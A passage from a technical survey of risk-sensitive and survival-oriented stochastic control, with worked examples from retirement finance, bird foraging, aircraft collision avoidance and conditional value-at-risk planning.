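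A controller with a fixed horizon T gains nothing by protecting the system after time T, which encourages what Borkar calls extravagance near the end. One remedy is to plan T periods ahead, carry out only the first action, and then plan again from the new state. Borkar considers this cumbersome when T is large and lets the horizon go to infinity instead.

Let τ be the time of collapse. The problem is to maximise the long-run average reward subject to

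lim (1/T) log P(τ > T) ≥ −d,

where d is the highest acceptable decay rate. For a stationary policy φ, let a(x) be the probability that the next state is safe, and let q(y|x) be the probability of moving to y given that it is safe. By the Donsker–Varadhan formula, φ meets the limit if some alternative chain ξ on the safe states satisfies

mean of [ −log a(x) + KL(ξ(·|x) ‖ q(·|x)) ] ≤ d,

where the mean is over the long-run distribution of ξ. The controller therefore searches for φ and ξ together. The policy φ determines the reward, and it also affects both a and q in the constraint.

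In Borkar's formulation, collapse is permanent, yet the long-run frequencies used to compute the reward must balance and lie entirely on safe states. A process that is certain to collapse has no such frequencies. The formulation makes sense if the frequencies come from the conditional moves q, or if the process restarts after each collapse.

Suppose the system in the wait-or-repair example follows the conditional moves and earns 10 in every period except during a repair, when it earns nothing. The controller may choose at random between waiting and repairing.

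| Action when strained | Decay rate | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always wait | 0.0238 | 10 |
| Repair with probability ⅓ | 0.0200 | 9.40 |
| Always repair | 0.0181 | 9.12 |

If the limit on the decay rate is 0.02, the best stationary policy is to repair with probability about ⅓. Randomising helps because always waiting exceeds the limit and always repairing is safer than necessary.

The search over φ and ξ is again a team problem, not a linear program. Borkar suggests alternating between the two, which gives a sequence of linear programs. For a fixed ξ, the left-hand side of the constraint is an upper bound on the decay rate, so every policy that satisfies the constraint meets the limit. But the bound can be loose. Starting from constant repair and its best ξ, the controller can lower the repair probability only to 0.92 in the first round. Updating ξ makes the bound exact for the new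 policy, which allows a further reduction. In this example, the repair probability approaches its best value of about ⅓ over successive rounds.

In general, the method may stop at a Nash point, where changing φ or ξ alone brings no improvement but changing both at once might. Similarly, if two people meet at the worse of two restaurants, neither gains by going to the better one alone.

A limit on the decay rate still allows a policy with a high risk of early collapse, as long as the surviving trajectories reach a safe enough region. This matters little when all safe states communicate and have similar values of ψ. Otherwise, the controller should also check the probability of surviving the horizons of interest.

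### How the best policy depends on θ

For finite chains that mix well enough, a small change in θ need not change the optimal policy, which makes the choice of θ less of a problem. Bäuerle, Pitera and Stettner (2024) show in *Blackwell Optimality and Policy Stability for Long-Run Risk Sensitive Stochastic Control* that the values of θ for these chains divide into countably many closed intervals, with one stationary policy optimal throughout each interval.

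For each stationary policy, the long-run criterion is an analytic function of θ. Two such functions are either identical or equal only at isolated points. There are finitely many stationary policies, so the best one can change only at isolated values of θ, where at least two policies tie. If only one stationary policy minimises the ordinary average cost, it remains optimal for all θ close enough to zero.

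The machine from the discussion of exponential utility has only one such change. (Fast running costs 1 per period, with a 2% chance of a repair costing 60, and careful running costs 3.)

| θ | Criterion per period, fast | Criterion per period, careful |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.16 | 3 |
| 0.01 | 2.54 | 3 |
| 0.02 | 3.08 | 3 |
| 0.05 | 5.92 | 3 |

The owner should run the machine fast if θ is below about 0.0187 and carefully if θ is above it. An owner who knows only that θ is between 0.03 and 0.3 should therefore run it carefully.

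Bäuerle and colleagues also show that each policy's criterion approaches a limit as θ grows. If one policy is best in the limit, it is optimal for all sufficiently large θ. For fast running the limit is 30.5, the average cost per period if the machine breaks down every time it runs. At that extreme the choice depends on whether a breakdown is possible, and no longer on its 2% probability.

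## Survival as the stated goal in finance, biology and engineering

Retirees living off their savings face a survival problem in which the catastrophe is running out of money. Common advice is to withdraw 4% of the initial savings in the first year and that amount, adjusted for inflation, every year after. According to *Risk Measures for DC Pension Plan Decumulation* (2025), a US retiree who followed this advice would not have run out of money in any historical 30-year period. But those periods overlap heavily, since a century of data contains only three separate ones, and the paper cites 2023 research suggesting that the safe rate may be much lower. It also cites work that used dynamic programming and found that retirees should not fix their share of stocks in advance.

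### Living off a fixed sum

Browne (2011), in *Survival and Growth with a Liability*, a reprint of a 1997 paper, studies an investor who withdraws money at a fixed rate c forever. Let r be the riskless interest rate, μ the average return on stocks and σ their volatility. If the investor holds an amount π in stocks, wealth W follows

dW = [rW + (μ−r)π − c] dt + σπ dw.

An investor who withdraws money at rate c and earns interest at rate r can avoid ruin by holding no stocks once wealth reaches c/r, because the interest then covers the withdrawals. *Maximising Survival, Growth, and Goal Reaching Under Borrowing Constraints* (Yener, 2012) describes Browne's division of wealth into a safe zone above this level and a danger zone below it, where no policy eliminates the risk of bankruptcy.

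In the danger zone, wealth shrinks at the rate c − rW without stocks. The best chance of survival comes from maximising the ratio of the drift of wealth to its variance,

[(μ−r)π − (c − rW)] / (σ²π²),

which gives

π = 2(c − rW)/(μ−r).

On average, the stocks then earn twice the shortfall, so wealth grows as fast as it would otherwise shrink. The volatility σ affects the chance of ruin but not the rule, because it multiplies the variance of every choice of π by the same factor.

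For example, suppose that after inflation the interest rate is 2%, stocks return 6% on average with a volatility of 20%, and the investor withdraws 4 per year. The safe level is 200. An investor with 100 has a shortfall of 2 per year and should put all 100 in stocks. The chance of ever running out of money is (1 − W/200)², or 25%.

The other 75% of trajectories approach 200 but never reach it, because the rule reduces the stock holding to zero as the shortfall disappears. So no policy is optimal for reaching the safe level before ruin. The investor can get as close as desired to a 75% chance of reaching it by following the rule until wealth is just below 200 and then holding a fixed amount of stocks.

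Above 200, survival is assured and the investor can pursue growth. Bonds worth 200 pay for the withdrawals, and the investor manages the surplus as if there were no withdrawals. With these numbers, maximising the long-run growth rate means putting the whole surplus in stocks, so someone with 250 holds 50 in stocks. The stock holding falls as wealth rises towards 200 and increases again beyond it.

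### Running out of money before death

*Optimal Investment Strategy to Minimize the Probability of Lifetime Ruin* (Young, 2004) accounts for the investor's death. If the death rate is a constant λ and τ is the time of ruin, the probability of ruin before death is E[exp(−λτ)]. This is the escape-time criterion for diffusions, with death as the random deadline.

Bayraktar and Young (2007), in *Minimizing the Probability of Lifetime Ruin under Borrowing Constraints*, give Young's solution. Let m = ½((μ−r)/σ)². The lowest probability of ruin is (1 − rW/c)^d, where d is the larger root of

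r d² − (r + λ + m) d + λ = 0,

and the best stock holding is

π = [(μ−r)/σ²] × (c/r − W)/(d − 1).

Suppose that λ is 0.04, which means that the investor lives another 25 years on average. Then d is 3.41.

| Wealth | Ruin ever, Browne's rule | Stocks, Browne's rule | Ruin before death, Young's rule | Stocks, Young's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 190 | 0.84 | 79 |
| 50 | 0.56 | 150 | 0.37 | 62 |
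| 100 | 0.25 | 100 | 0.094 | 41 |
| 150 | 0.06 | 50 | 0.009 | 21 |

A mortal investor needs less stock because the money only has to last until death. With 100 and no stocks, the money lasts 35 years, and the investor has a 25% chance of outliving it. Young's rule reduces the risk of ruin before death to 9.4%. Browne's rule, which also guards against ruin in the distant future, reduces it to 15%.

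Under both rules, poor investors borrow. Under Young's rule, someone with 10 borrows 69 to hold 79 in stocks. Like bold play in a casino, this is reasonable if only survival counts. Without borrowing, the money would last about two and a half years, and the chance of ruin would be 90% instead of 84%. But Bayraktar and Young doubt that any credible financial adviser would recommend such borrowing, and they solve the problem again with borrowing forbidden. In the example, the ban doesn't change the stock holding above a wealth of about 59, where Young's rule requires no borrowing. Below that level, the investor puts everything in stocks.

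One argument for minimising the probability of ruin is that people may find this goal easier to understand than a utility function. Bayraktar and Young show that if an investor spends a fixed proportion of wealth and can't borrow, minimising the probability of ruin leads to the same investments as maximising expected utility when utility is a power of consumption.

A constant death rate is unrealistic, since a 90-year-old is much more likely to die within a year than a 65-year-old. Liang and Young (2022), in *A Simple and Nearly Optimal Investment Strategy*, let the death rate change with age and find that a simple rule based on the earlier work gives a probability of ruin quite close to the lowest possible.

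### When ruin is rare

Ruin is unlikely if the investor spends only slightly more than the interest. In *Risk Sensitive Control of the Lifetime Ruin Problem*, Bayraktar and Cohen (2015) study the limit as the gap between spending and interest shrinks to zero. The investor minimises an exponential criterion with a penalty for ruin and a running penalty for being close to ruin. As in other small-noise problems, the limit is a game against an opponent who controls the noise.

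Suppose that the shortfall is a constant k and there is no running penalty. For an investor who is still at risk, their rule is to hold

π = (μ−r)k / [σ²(λ + m)]

in stocks. In this case the rule also minimises the probability of ruin exactly, not only in the limit. If wealth is w above the ruin level, the probability is

exp(−(λ + m) w/k).

With the earlier market and death rate, an investor with wealth of 50 and a shortfall of 0.5 per year holds 8.3 in stocks and has a 0.25% chance of ruin, compared with 1.8% without stocks.

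In the game, the opponent's best strategy is to cancel the extra return on stocks over bonds. The investor's wealth then falls at rate k however it is invested, and ruin takes w/k years, or 100 in the example. For ruin to occur, the investor must live that long, which contributes λ per year to the formula's exponent, and stocks must do no better than bonds over that time, which contributes m per year. Ruin is therefore most likely to come from a very long life with poor stock returns throughout.

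The running penalty makes the investor hold more stocks near the ruin level, to get away from it sooner. Above a certain wealth, which Bayraktar and Cohen call the safe level, the investor following their rule holds no stocks. Ruin is still possible there, unlike in Browne's safe zone, but its probability is so small that even the large penalty for ruin does not affect the criterion in the limit. A larger penalty would raise the safe level. An investor who wanted only to minimise the probability of ruin would still hold stocks above the safe level.

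### Bankruptcy and expected utility

The investors discussed so far cannot choose how much to spend. *Bankruptcy and Expected Utility Maximization* (Dutta, 1992), a Columbia University discussion paper, considers an agent whose actions affect both present enjoyment and the risk of bankruptcy. Each action gives wealth a drift m and a variance v per unit of time, and yields a utility that depends on m and v. Utility is zero after bankruptcy, which the agent can never rule out because no action has zero variance.

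A survival maximiser uses the same action at every level of wealth. If the agent starts with wealth y and always uses an action with positive drift, the probability of eventual bankruptcy is exp(−2(m/v)y). The best action is therefore the one with the highest ratio of mean to variance. Dutta also solves a discounted version, in which the agent gives more weight to early bankruptcies. The best action is then the one that maximises

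[m + √(m² + 2vδ)] / v,

where δ is the discount rate. It is again the same at all levels of wealth.

An agent who maximises expected discounted utility usually changes their action as their wealth grows. Dutta proves that a richer agent chooses a higher variance, or a lower mean together with a lower ratio of mean to variance. If utility is the sum of a term in the mean and a term in the variance, and the best action is never at the edge of the available range, the richer agent chooses both a higher variance and a lower mean.

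A simple example has two actions. The careful one has mean 1, variance 2 and utility 1, and the risky one has mean ½, variance 4 and utility 2. With a discount rate of 5%, the utility maximiser takes the careful action when wealth is below about 4.2 and the risky one above that. The table gives the probability of eventual bankruptcy.

| Initial wealth | Survival maximiser | Utility maximiser | Always risky |
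|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.135 | 0.171 | 0.607 |
| 10 | 0.00005 | 0.013 | 0.082 |
| 20 | 0.000000002 | 0.001 | 0.007 |

Poor utility maximisers and poor survival maximisers behave alike and face similar risks. At a wealth of 20, the utility maximiser is about 500,000 times as likely to go bankrupt as the survival maximiser, although its risk is still only 1 in 1,000. Dutta proves that unless the same actions are always optimal for both objectives, the survival maximiser's discounted probability of failure becomes negligible relative to the utility maximiser's as initial wealth grows.

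Patience can bring utility maximisation closer to survival maximisation. Dutta applies the model to a person with an uncertain income who decides how much to consume. As the discount rate approaches zero, optimal consumption falls to zero at every level of wealth, because any extra risk of bankruptcy threatens an almost unlimited future. A sufficiently patient utility maximiser in this model therefore behaves almost like a survival maximiser, who never consumes anything. In the standard model without bankruptcy, a very patient person instead consumes their average income.

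Companies face a similar choice when they pay dividends. In standard models, a company that maximises expected discounted dividends pays out all cash above a fixed barrier, and so is certain to go bankrupt eventually. *Survival versus Profit Maximization in a Dynamic Stochastic Experiment* describes a laboratory version in which people withdrew earnings from a randomly changing cash reserve. They moved towards the policy with the highest expected earnings when it also gave a high rate of survival, but kept more cash than it required when earnings and survival conflicted.

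### Birds that must survive the night

A small bird in winter has to eat enough during the day to survive the night. *Starvation and predation in a patchy environment* (1990) notes that the bird's risk of starvation depends on the variance of its food intake as well as the mean. Stephens (1981), in *The Logic of Risk-Sensitive Foraging Preferences*, based the energy-budget rule on this dependence, so that an animal should choose the more variable food source if it expects to fall short of its needs, and the steadier one otherwise.

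A bird that needs 10 units of food by nightfall will die if it chooses a source that always gives 8, but has an even chance of survival if it chooses one that gives 4 or 12 with equal probability. If it needs only 6, the steady source guarantees survival, while the variable one still gives an even chance.

The rule also applies when intake has a normal distribution with mean M and standard deviation s. If the bird needs R, its chance of survival is Φ((M − R)/s), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. With a mean of 8 and a need of 10, increasing s from 1 to 4 raises the chance from 2% to 31%. With a need of 6, the same change lowers it from 98% to 69%. When the need is 10, the bird should also accept a somewhat lower mean in exchange for enough extra variance, since a source with mean 7 and standard deviation 6 also gives a 31% chance.

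A bird that makes several choices in a day can improve its chance of survival by adapting to how much food it has found so far. Suppose it needs 7 units and has three periods left. In each period it can take a sure 2 units or gamble on an even chance of 0 or 4. Taking the sure food every time gives 6, which isn't enough. If the bird gambles every time, it needs at least two wins, which has probability ½. The best policy is to gamble first. After a win, the bird needs only 3 more units and can take the sure food twice. After a loss, it has to win both remaining gambles. Its chance of survival is then ½ + ½ × ¼ = 0.625. Dall and Boyd (2002), in *Provisioning under the risk of starvation*, use a dynamic model of this kind for parents that repeatedly choose between foraging and bringing food to their young.

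Experiments on juncos, small North American songbirds, gave the rule early support. Caraco, Martindale and Whittam (1980), in *An Empirical Demonstration of Risk-Sensitive Foraging Preferences*, let captive birds choose between two feeding stations with the same mean reward. One might always give two seeds, while the other gave none or four with equal probability. After one hour without food, when the birds could expect to meet their daily needs, they preferred the steady station. After four hours without food, and with longer waits between trials, they preferred the variable one. Caraco and colleagues (1990) later varied the temperature. The birds preferred the steady reward at 19 °C and the variable one at 1 °C, when keeping warm takes more energy.

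Later reviews were less favourable to the energy-budget rule. *Risky Theories* (Kacelnik and Bateson, 1996) reviewed experiments on many species and found that animals usually avoid variation in the amount of food or are indifferent to it, but usually prefer variation in the delay before the food arrives. The rule does not explain this difference. *Triumphs and Trials of the Risk Paradigm* (Kacelnik and El Mouden, 2013) concluded that the evidence for the rule as a general account of animal behaviour is weak.

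These results don't refute the mathematics, which gives the best choice for an animal if only survival until the next morning matters. In many experiments, a choice involves only a few seeds, and the animal may be far from starvation. The choice then hardly changes its chance of survival, so other influences, such as how animals perceive and remember quantities, could easily determine the result.

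### Safe sets and targets in continuous spaces

Engineers often have an explicit limit to respect, such as a minimum distance between aircraft, and a state that includes continuous quantities such as position and speed. *Probabilistic reachability and safety for controlled discrete time stochastic hybrid systems* (Abate, Prandini and colleagues, 2008) sets out the survival recursion for hybrid systems, which combine such quantities with a discrete mode, such as whether an autopilot is climbing or cruising. The recursion is the same as for finite chains, except that an integral over the safe set replaces the sum over safe states.

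In a reach-avoid problem, the controller must also reach a target set K by time T without first leaving the safe set S. The highest probability of success satisfies

V_t(x) = 1 if x is in K,
V_t(x) = 0 if x is outside S,
V_t(x) = max over u of E[V_{t+1}(next state)] otherwise,

with V_T(x) equal to 1 in K and 0 elsewhere. A pure safety problem has no target, and the controller succeeds by staying in S until T.

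*On a Problem of Stochastic Reach-Avoid Set Characterization*, by Mohajerin Esfahani, Chatterjee and Lygeros, treats the problem for diffusions. In its example, a swimmer tries to reach an island before the current carries them over a waterfall. The swimmer's speed is fixed, so they choose only the direction. The best direction at any moment is the one in which the probability of success increases fastest, which need not be toward the island. The problem is to find the starting points from which the swimmer can succeed with at least a given probability. De Angelis and Ekström's 2026 work on diffusions covers the extreme case in which no failure is acceptable.

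Ding, Kamgarpour and colleagues, in *A Stochastic Games Framework for Verification and Control*, add a hostile disturbance d. In the last line of the recursion, the controller maximises the worst value over d:

V_t(x) = max over u of min over d of E[V_{t+1}(next state)].

The opponent sees the controller's action before choosing d. This assumption is pessimistic, but it leaves the controller no reason to randomise. If both moved at the same time, a predictable controller could be at a disadvantage.

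In one of their examples, the next state is 2x + u + d + η, where x is the current state, the controller chooses u, an opponent chooses d, and η is random noise. Both u and d are between −1 and 1, and η is uniform over the same range. The controller has one step to bring the state into the interval from −¼ to ¼. From x = 0.4, the best action is u = −0.8, which cancels 2x. The chance of success is then ¼ if d = 0, but the opponent can reduce it to ⅛ by choosing d = 1 or d = −1.

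Ding and colleagues also compute when an aircraft should turn to avoid another whose intentions are unknown. Each aircraft can fly straight, turn left or turn right, the wind is random, and the two must stay at least 5 nautical miles apart. They find the region of relative positions and headings from which the first aircraft can keep this distance for two and a half minutes with at least 99% probability, whatever the other does. Under the resulting policy, the pilot may fly straight when the aircraft are far apart but must turn as the other aircraft approaches the boundary of this region.

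### The cost of a grid

Ding and colleagues solve the aircraft problem numerically by dividing each coordinate of the relative position and heading into small steps. Their grid has 121, 81 and 73 points in the three directions, so the program has to store about 715,000 values for each time step. They report that grids are usually practical only for up to about four continuous dimensions. However, they can do the calculation in advance, so an aircraft only has to look up the best action in a table.

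Linear programming offers a way to avoid the grid. For states in S but outside K, the function V_t is the smallest one that satisfies

V_t(x) ≥ E[V_{t+1}(next state)]

for every state and every action. It must also be at least 1 in K and at least 0 elsewhere. One can therefore find V_t by minimising its average over the states subject to these inequalities. In a continuous space, the program has infinitely many unknowns and constraints.

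Držajić, Kariotoglou and colleagues (2017), in *A Semidefinite Programming Approach to Control Synthesis for Stochastic Reach-Avoid Problems*, make this manageable by restricting V_t to polynomials of degree four. Each constraint then requires a polynomial to be non-negative on a given set. A sufficient condition uses sums of squares, which are never negative and which semidefinite programming can search for efficiently. The system's equations must also be polynomial.

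In a two-dimensional test, the grid took 638 seconds and the polynomials took less than 11. The most accurate polynomial overestimated the probability of success by 0.19 on average, but its policy performed about as well as the grid's. The least accurate had an average error of 0.36, and its policy did only about 1 percentage point worse. A polynomial can rank actions well even if its values are wrong.

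The method is less helpful for certifying that a system is safe, because it gives an upper bound on the probability of success. An upper bound can prove that no controller meets a requirement, but not that a particular controller does. To show that one does, engineers need a lower bound or many simulated trajectories.

The method also works in higher dimensions. With ten state variables and ten controls, the search for the polynomials took 153 seconds with general sums of squares and 8 seconds with a more restricted class. On linear systems with eight states and controls in total, the resulting policies succeeded about 10 to 12 percentage points less often than policies based on sums of bell-shaped functions, but the method using bell-shaped functions handled only linear systems with at most eight dimensions.

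### Survival beside other aims

A controller usually needs an aim besides survival, because an aircraft could avoid mid-air collisions by never taking off.

| Plan | Cost | Probability of failure |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 5% |
| B | 10 | 2% |
| C | 30 | 1% |
| D | 1,000 | 0.999% |

Under a lexicographic order, the controller first maximises the probability of survival and considers cost only to break ties. It therefore chooses plan D, which costs 970 more than C and raises the survival probability by 1 in 100,000. The order makes more sense when several policies are perfectly safe. Browne's investor in effect follows it, pursuing survival below the safe level and growth above it.

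Another approach is to minimise the expected cost plus a penalty η times the probability of failure. The best plan is A if η is below about 333, B between 333 and 2,000, C between 2,000 and 97 million, and D above that. The ordinary Bellman recursion applies, since the penalty is just an additional cost on failure. If the process continues after a failure, the state must also record whether one has occurred, because the penalty applies only once.

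Many people find it hard to assign a cost to a catastrophe and prefer to set a chance constraint, an upper limit on the probability of failure. With a limit of 3%, the lowest-cost acceptable plan is B, at a cost of 10. A controller that may randomise can reduce the expected cost to 6.67 by choosing A with probability ⅓ and B with probability ⅔, which makes the risk exactly 3%.

The penalty η and the limit are closely related. At η = 333, A and B are equally good under the controller's objective, so it can use the mixture that just meets the limit. Patil's 2025 path-integral algorithm relies on this link. In finance, Bayraktar and Young (2012), in *Maximizing Utility of Consumption Subject to a Constraint on the Probability*, solve the problem of a person who maximises the utility of consumption until death or bankruptcy, subject to a limit on the probability that bankruptcy comes first.

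### Adding up the risks of separate steps

A limit on the probability of failure over a whole trajectory is harder to handle than a limit at each step. Many engineers therefore use a simple bound, according to which the probability of at least one failure is at most the sum of the probabilities at the separate steps. With a 1% risk at each of 50 steps, the bound is 50%. If the risks are independent, the true probability is

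1 − 0.99^50 = 39.5%.

The bound is too high because it counts a trajectory with two failures twice.

If the risks are independent and the limit is low, the error is small. To keep the total below 10%, the bound allows a risk of 0.2% at each step, and the exact calculation allows 0.21%. The error can be much larger if failures tend to last. Suppose a river stays above a safe height for ten days whenever it floods. The sum of the daily probabilities counts each flood ten times, so a 10% limit on the sum reduces the true chance of a flood to 1% or less. This could force a reservoir operator to waste a lot of water for little benefit. The survival recursion avoids this because it counts only the first failure on each trajectory.

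Controlling only the risk at each moment can let the long-term risk grow too large. A car that keeps the chance of an accident below 0.01% in every second can still have about a 30% chance of an accident within an hour if it stays close to that limit. Wang, Jing and colleagues (2024), in *Myopically Verifiable Probabilistic Certificates for Safe Control and Learning*, point out that many fast controllers have this weakness, while methods that calculate the long-term risk are often too slow to run in real time.

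Their remedy is to calculate the long-term probability in advance and control how it changes. Let P(x) be the probability of staying safe for the next T seconds from state x, and let 1 − ε be the lowest acceptable value. The controller may take any action for which the expected rate of change of P is at least

−α[P(x) − (1 − ε)],

for some positive constant α. While P is well above the limit, the controller may take actions that reduce it, but at the limit it may no longer do so. If P starts above 1 − ε, its average over all trajectories then stays there. The controller only has to look an instant ahead, and for many systems the condition is linear in the action and so easy to check.

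The horizon moves forward with time, so the guarantee always covers only the next T seconds, not the whole operation. If T is ten minutes and each separate ten-minute period has an independent 1% risk of failure, the chance of at least one failure in ten hours is 45%.

### Why a fixed limit can be inconsistent over time

A chance constraint raises the same difficulty as a penalty on variance, because the best plan at the start may violate the constraint later. Suppose a courier must keep the risk of losing a cargo below 5%. Halfway through, the courier learns whether the cargo is ordinary or urgent, with equal probability. A short cut then carries a 10% risk and saves 10 if the cargo is ordinary or 30 if it is urgent.

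The best initial plan is to take the short cut only if the cargo is urgent. The total risk is then ½ × 10% = 5%, and the average saving is 15. But once the courier learns that the cargo is urgent, following the plan carries a 10% risk. If the 5% limit is applied again at that point, the courier can take the short cut only with probability ½. If the cargo turns out to be ordinary, the courier can also take the short cut with probability ½ under the reapplied limit, although the original plan ruled it out. The overall risk is still 5%, but the average saving drops from 15 to 10.

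A fixed penalty for failure avoids this inconsistency. If the penalty is 200 per lost cargo, the short cut has an expected penalty of 20, so the courier takes it only if the cargo is urgent. This is the best decision both before and after the courier learns whether the cargo is urgent.

The courier can also keep the limit but treat the remaining risk as a budget. The original plan budgets a 10% risk for the urgent case and none for the ordinary one, and the courier stays within the budget for whichever case occurs. This requires state augmentation, since the courier has to remember the budget as well as the position.

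## Other functions of the trajectory, and discounting, 1976 to 2026

The courier who tracks a remaining risk budget is using state augmentation, which means adding a summary of the past to the state so that dynamic programming applies again. Most objectives other than a mean or an exponential require it.

Suppose a contractor has a budget of 6 for a job with two stages. The first stage costs 0 or 4 with equal probability. For the second, the contractor can use a standard method that costs 5, or an experimental one that costs 0 with probability 0.4 and 10 otherwise. The contractor wants to maximise the probability of staying within the budget.

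| Cost of first stage | Budget left | Success with standard method | Success with experimental method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 2 | 0 | 0.4 |

The contractor should use the standard method after a cheap first stage and the experimental one after an expensive first stage. This policy succeeds with probability 0.7, whereas a contractor who ignores the first bill can reach only 0.5. Someone who minimised the mean cost would use the standard method in both cases. Someone with an exponential criterion would also make the same choice whatever the first stage cost, because the cost already incurred does not affect the comparison between the methods.

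### Adding the cost so far to the state

Let s be the cost so far and U any function of the total cost. *More Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes*, which traces the idea to work by Kreps in 1977, replaces the state x with the pair (x, s). The recursion for minimising E[U(C)] is then

V_t(x, s) = min over u of Σ_y p(y | x, u) V_{t+1}(y, s + c(x, u)), with V_T(x, s) = U(s).

Each cost only changes s, so the objective has a single term at the end and no separate cost term. This is an ordinary control problem, so the best action depends only on x, s and the time.

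The general theorem assumes that U is continuous and strictly increasing. A threshold objective violates both conditions because its U jumps from 1 to 0 at k, but the recursion works for any U when there are finitely many states and actions. If costs can't be negative, the controller can merge all totals above k into one "dead" state, which makes staying within a budget a survival problem on the larger state space.

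The drawback is the number of pairs of state and total cost. With 10 states, 20 periods and whole-number costs from 0 to 10 in each period, there are up to 2,010 pairs at the end instead of 10 states. If each period has its own two possible costs, and the costs aren't all multiples of a common unit, there can be about a million different totals after 20 periods, and the controller then has to round them.

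Other objectives need other summaries of the past. To limit the highest level a river reaches, the controller must remember the highest level so far. In *Risk-Aware General-Utility Markov Decision Processes*, Santos, Vital and colleagues (2026) consider objectives that depend on how often the process visits each state, such as a robot that should explore several rooms as evenly as possible. A policy that uses only the present state and the time is not enough here, so they expand the state to include the record of visits. This can take a great deal of computation, since there are more than 4 trillion ways to divide 100 visits among ten rooms.

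### Conditional value-at-risk

A threshold probability does not depend on how far the total exceeds the threshold. With a threshold of 500, a 1% chance of losing 10,000 counts the same as a 1% chance of losing 100,000. Conditional value-at-risk at level α distinguishes them because it is the mean of the worst fraction α of outcomes. At α = 5%, the two gambles have values of 2,000 and 20,000.

For a cost C it also has the formula

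CVaR_α(C) = min over z of [ z + (1/α) E[max(C − z, 0)] ].

For a fixed z, this is the expected value of a function of the total cost, so the augmented recursion applies with U(s) = max(s − z, 0). The controller solves the problem for each candidate z and keeps the best result.

Suppose a process ends at no cost with probability ½. Otherwise the controller chooses between a sure cost of 10 and an even chance of 0 or 18. The level is α = ½. It is enough to try the three possible totals, 0, 10 and 18, as values of z.

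| z | Value with the sure cost | Value with the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 9 |
| 10 | 10 | 14 |
| 18 | 18 | 18 |

The best plan is to gamble, because the average cost over the worst half of the outcomes is then 9. But if the controller reaches the choice and applies the same criterion again from there, the average over the worst half of the gamble's outcomes is 18, so the sure cost of 10 is better by that criterion. The original plan is therefore not time-consistent. The controller can still follow it by keeping z = 0 from the initial calculation, because later decisions for a fixed z never conflict with earlier ones.

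A related measure needs no extra state. At level α, the entropic value-at-risk of a cost is

min over θ > 0 of [ (1/θ) log E[exp(θC)] + (1/θ) log(1/α) ].

This measure is the highest mean cost that an opponent limited to a relative entropy of log(1/α) can cause, so it matches Petersen's method of fixing a tolerance and then choosing θ. The policy and θ both minimise the same quantity, so they can be chosen in either order. The controller can therefore solve an ordinary exponential problem for each θ and keep the best result. However, the measure is very cautious. At α = 5%, it is about 7,700 for the 1% chance of losing 10,000.

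### A popular shortcut that fails

Many researchers have tried storing a risk level between 0 and 1 instead of the accumulated cost. Hau, Delage and colleagues proved in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) that the resulting algorithms can return the wrong answer for conditional value-at-risk, no matter how finely they divide the risk levels.

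The shortcut describes conditional value-at-risk for rewards as the lowest mean that an opponent can cause by raising the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most 1/α. In the recursion, the opponent first changes the probabilities of the next states. If the opponent multiplies a state's probability by r, the risk level there becomes αr. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025) writes the risk level after several steps as α times the product of all the factors so far.

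In the counterexample, a process starts in state A or B with equal probability, and α is ½. State B gives a reward of 10. In state A the controller can take a reward of 0 or a gamble that gives −50 with probability 0.4 and 100 with probability 0.6. The worst half of the outcomes has a mean of 0 if the controller declines the gamble and −14 if it accepts, so the true optimum is 0.

The shortcut gives 4. The opponent's best choice is to raise the probability of A to 0.6, which makes the risk level there 0.6. The worst 60% of the gamble then has a mean of 0, the same as taking nothing, and the total is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. If the probability of A were higher, the controller in the recursion would choose the gamble, and if it were lower, the controller would take nothing. Either way the value would be above 4. In the actual problem, the controller must choose a policy before the opponent chooses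 the worst probabilities for it. Because the two actions tie in the recursion, the recursion may select the gamble, whose true value is −14.

The error went unnoticed for years, probably because the shortcut is correct for evaluating a fixed policy. Hau and colleagues trace it to a 2015 paper whose method others had widely adopted, including for planning the movements of automated vehicles. They also show that a similar shortcut for entropic value-at-risk fails even for a fixed policy. A shortcut for value-at-risk, a quantile of the outcome, does work, because its formula only maximises over the risk levels and has no opponent. These errors don't affect methods that store the accumulated cost.

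### Why the mean and the exponential are special

The mean and the exponential are the only continuous objectives that satisfy both conditions in the theorem of Marthe and colleagues. The first condition, on mixtures, reduces the objective to the expected value of some function. Conditional value-at-risk violates it, because the sure cost of 10 and the gamble reverse order when each is mixed with an equal chance of no cost. Given the first condition, the second, on fixed sums, is the delta property, which only linear and exponential functions satisfy. The contractor's threshold violates it, because adding 4 to both of the contractor's options reverses their order.

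Continuity here means that a small change in the distribution of outcomes changes the objective only slightly. Quantiles and threshold probabilities are not continuous, so the theorem does not cover them, but they fail anyway because each violates one of the two conditions. The theorem also concerns methods that must work for every controlled Markov chain, so another objective may still work in a particular chain.

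State augmentation removes the second condition, because the controller knows the sum already accumulated, but it does not remove the first. One augmented recursion is therefore enough for any expected utility, while conditional value-at-risk also needs a search over z.

Approximation is much easier if the policy is fixed. Marthe and colleagues represent the distribution of the total reward by N equally likely values and recompute it at each step. Over H steps with rewards in a range of width R, the average error in these values is at most H²R/(2N), and the error in conditional value-at-risk is at most 1/α times that. In a test with 70 steps and N = 1,000, the error in the distribution was about half the bound.

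### Should a plan depend on what might have happened?

In *Risk-Aware Decision Making and Dynamic Programming*, Defourny, Ernst and Wehenkel question any criterion that violates the first condition. Under such a criterion, a controller who knows the present state must still consider how likely the states that did not occur were. They find this paradoxical, and the objection is serious if the controller is free to reconsider.

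The objection has less force if someone sets a limit on the overall risk in advance. A regulator who licenses a plant for 40 years may reasonably care about the total probability of an accident and allow more risk in situations where avoiding it would be very costly. The operator then needs a way to commit to the plan.

The reduction in mean reward from requiring consistency varies. In a two-stage example by Defourny and colleagues, the controller maximises the mean reward while keeping the probability of a positive reward at 50% or more. If the controller can randomise, the best plan earns 1.32 on average, or 1.29 if it must meet the 50% requirement separately in each intermediate state. Without randomising, the corresponding averages are 1.12 and 0.92.

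### Discounting makes risk aversion fade

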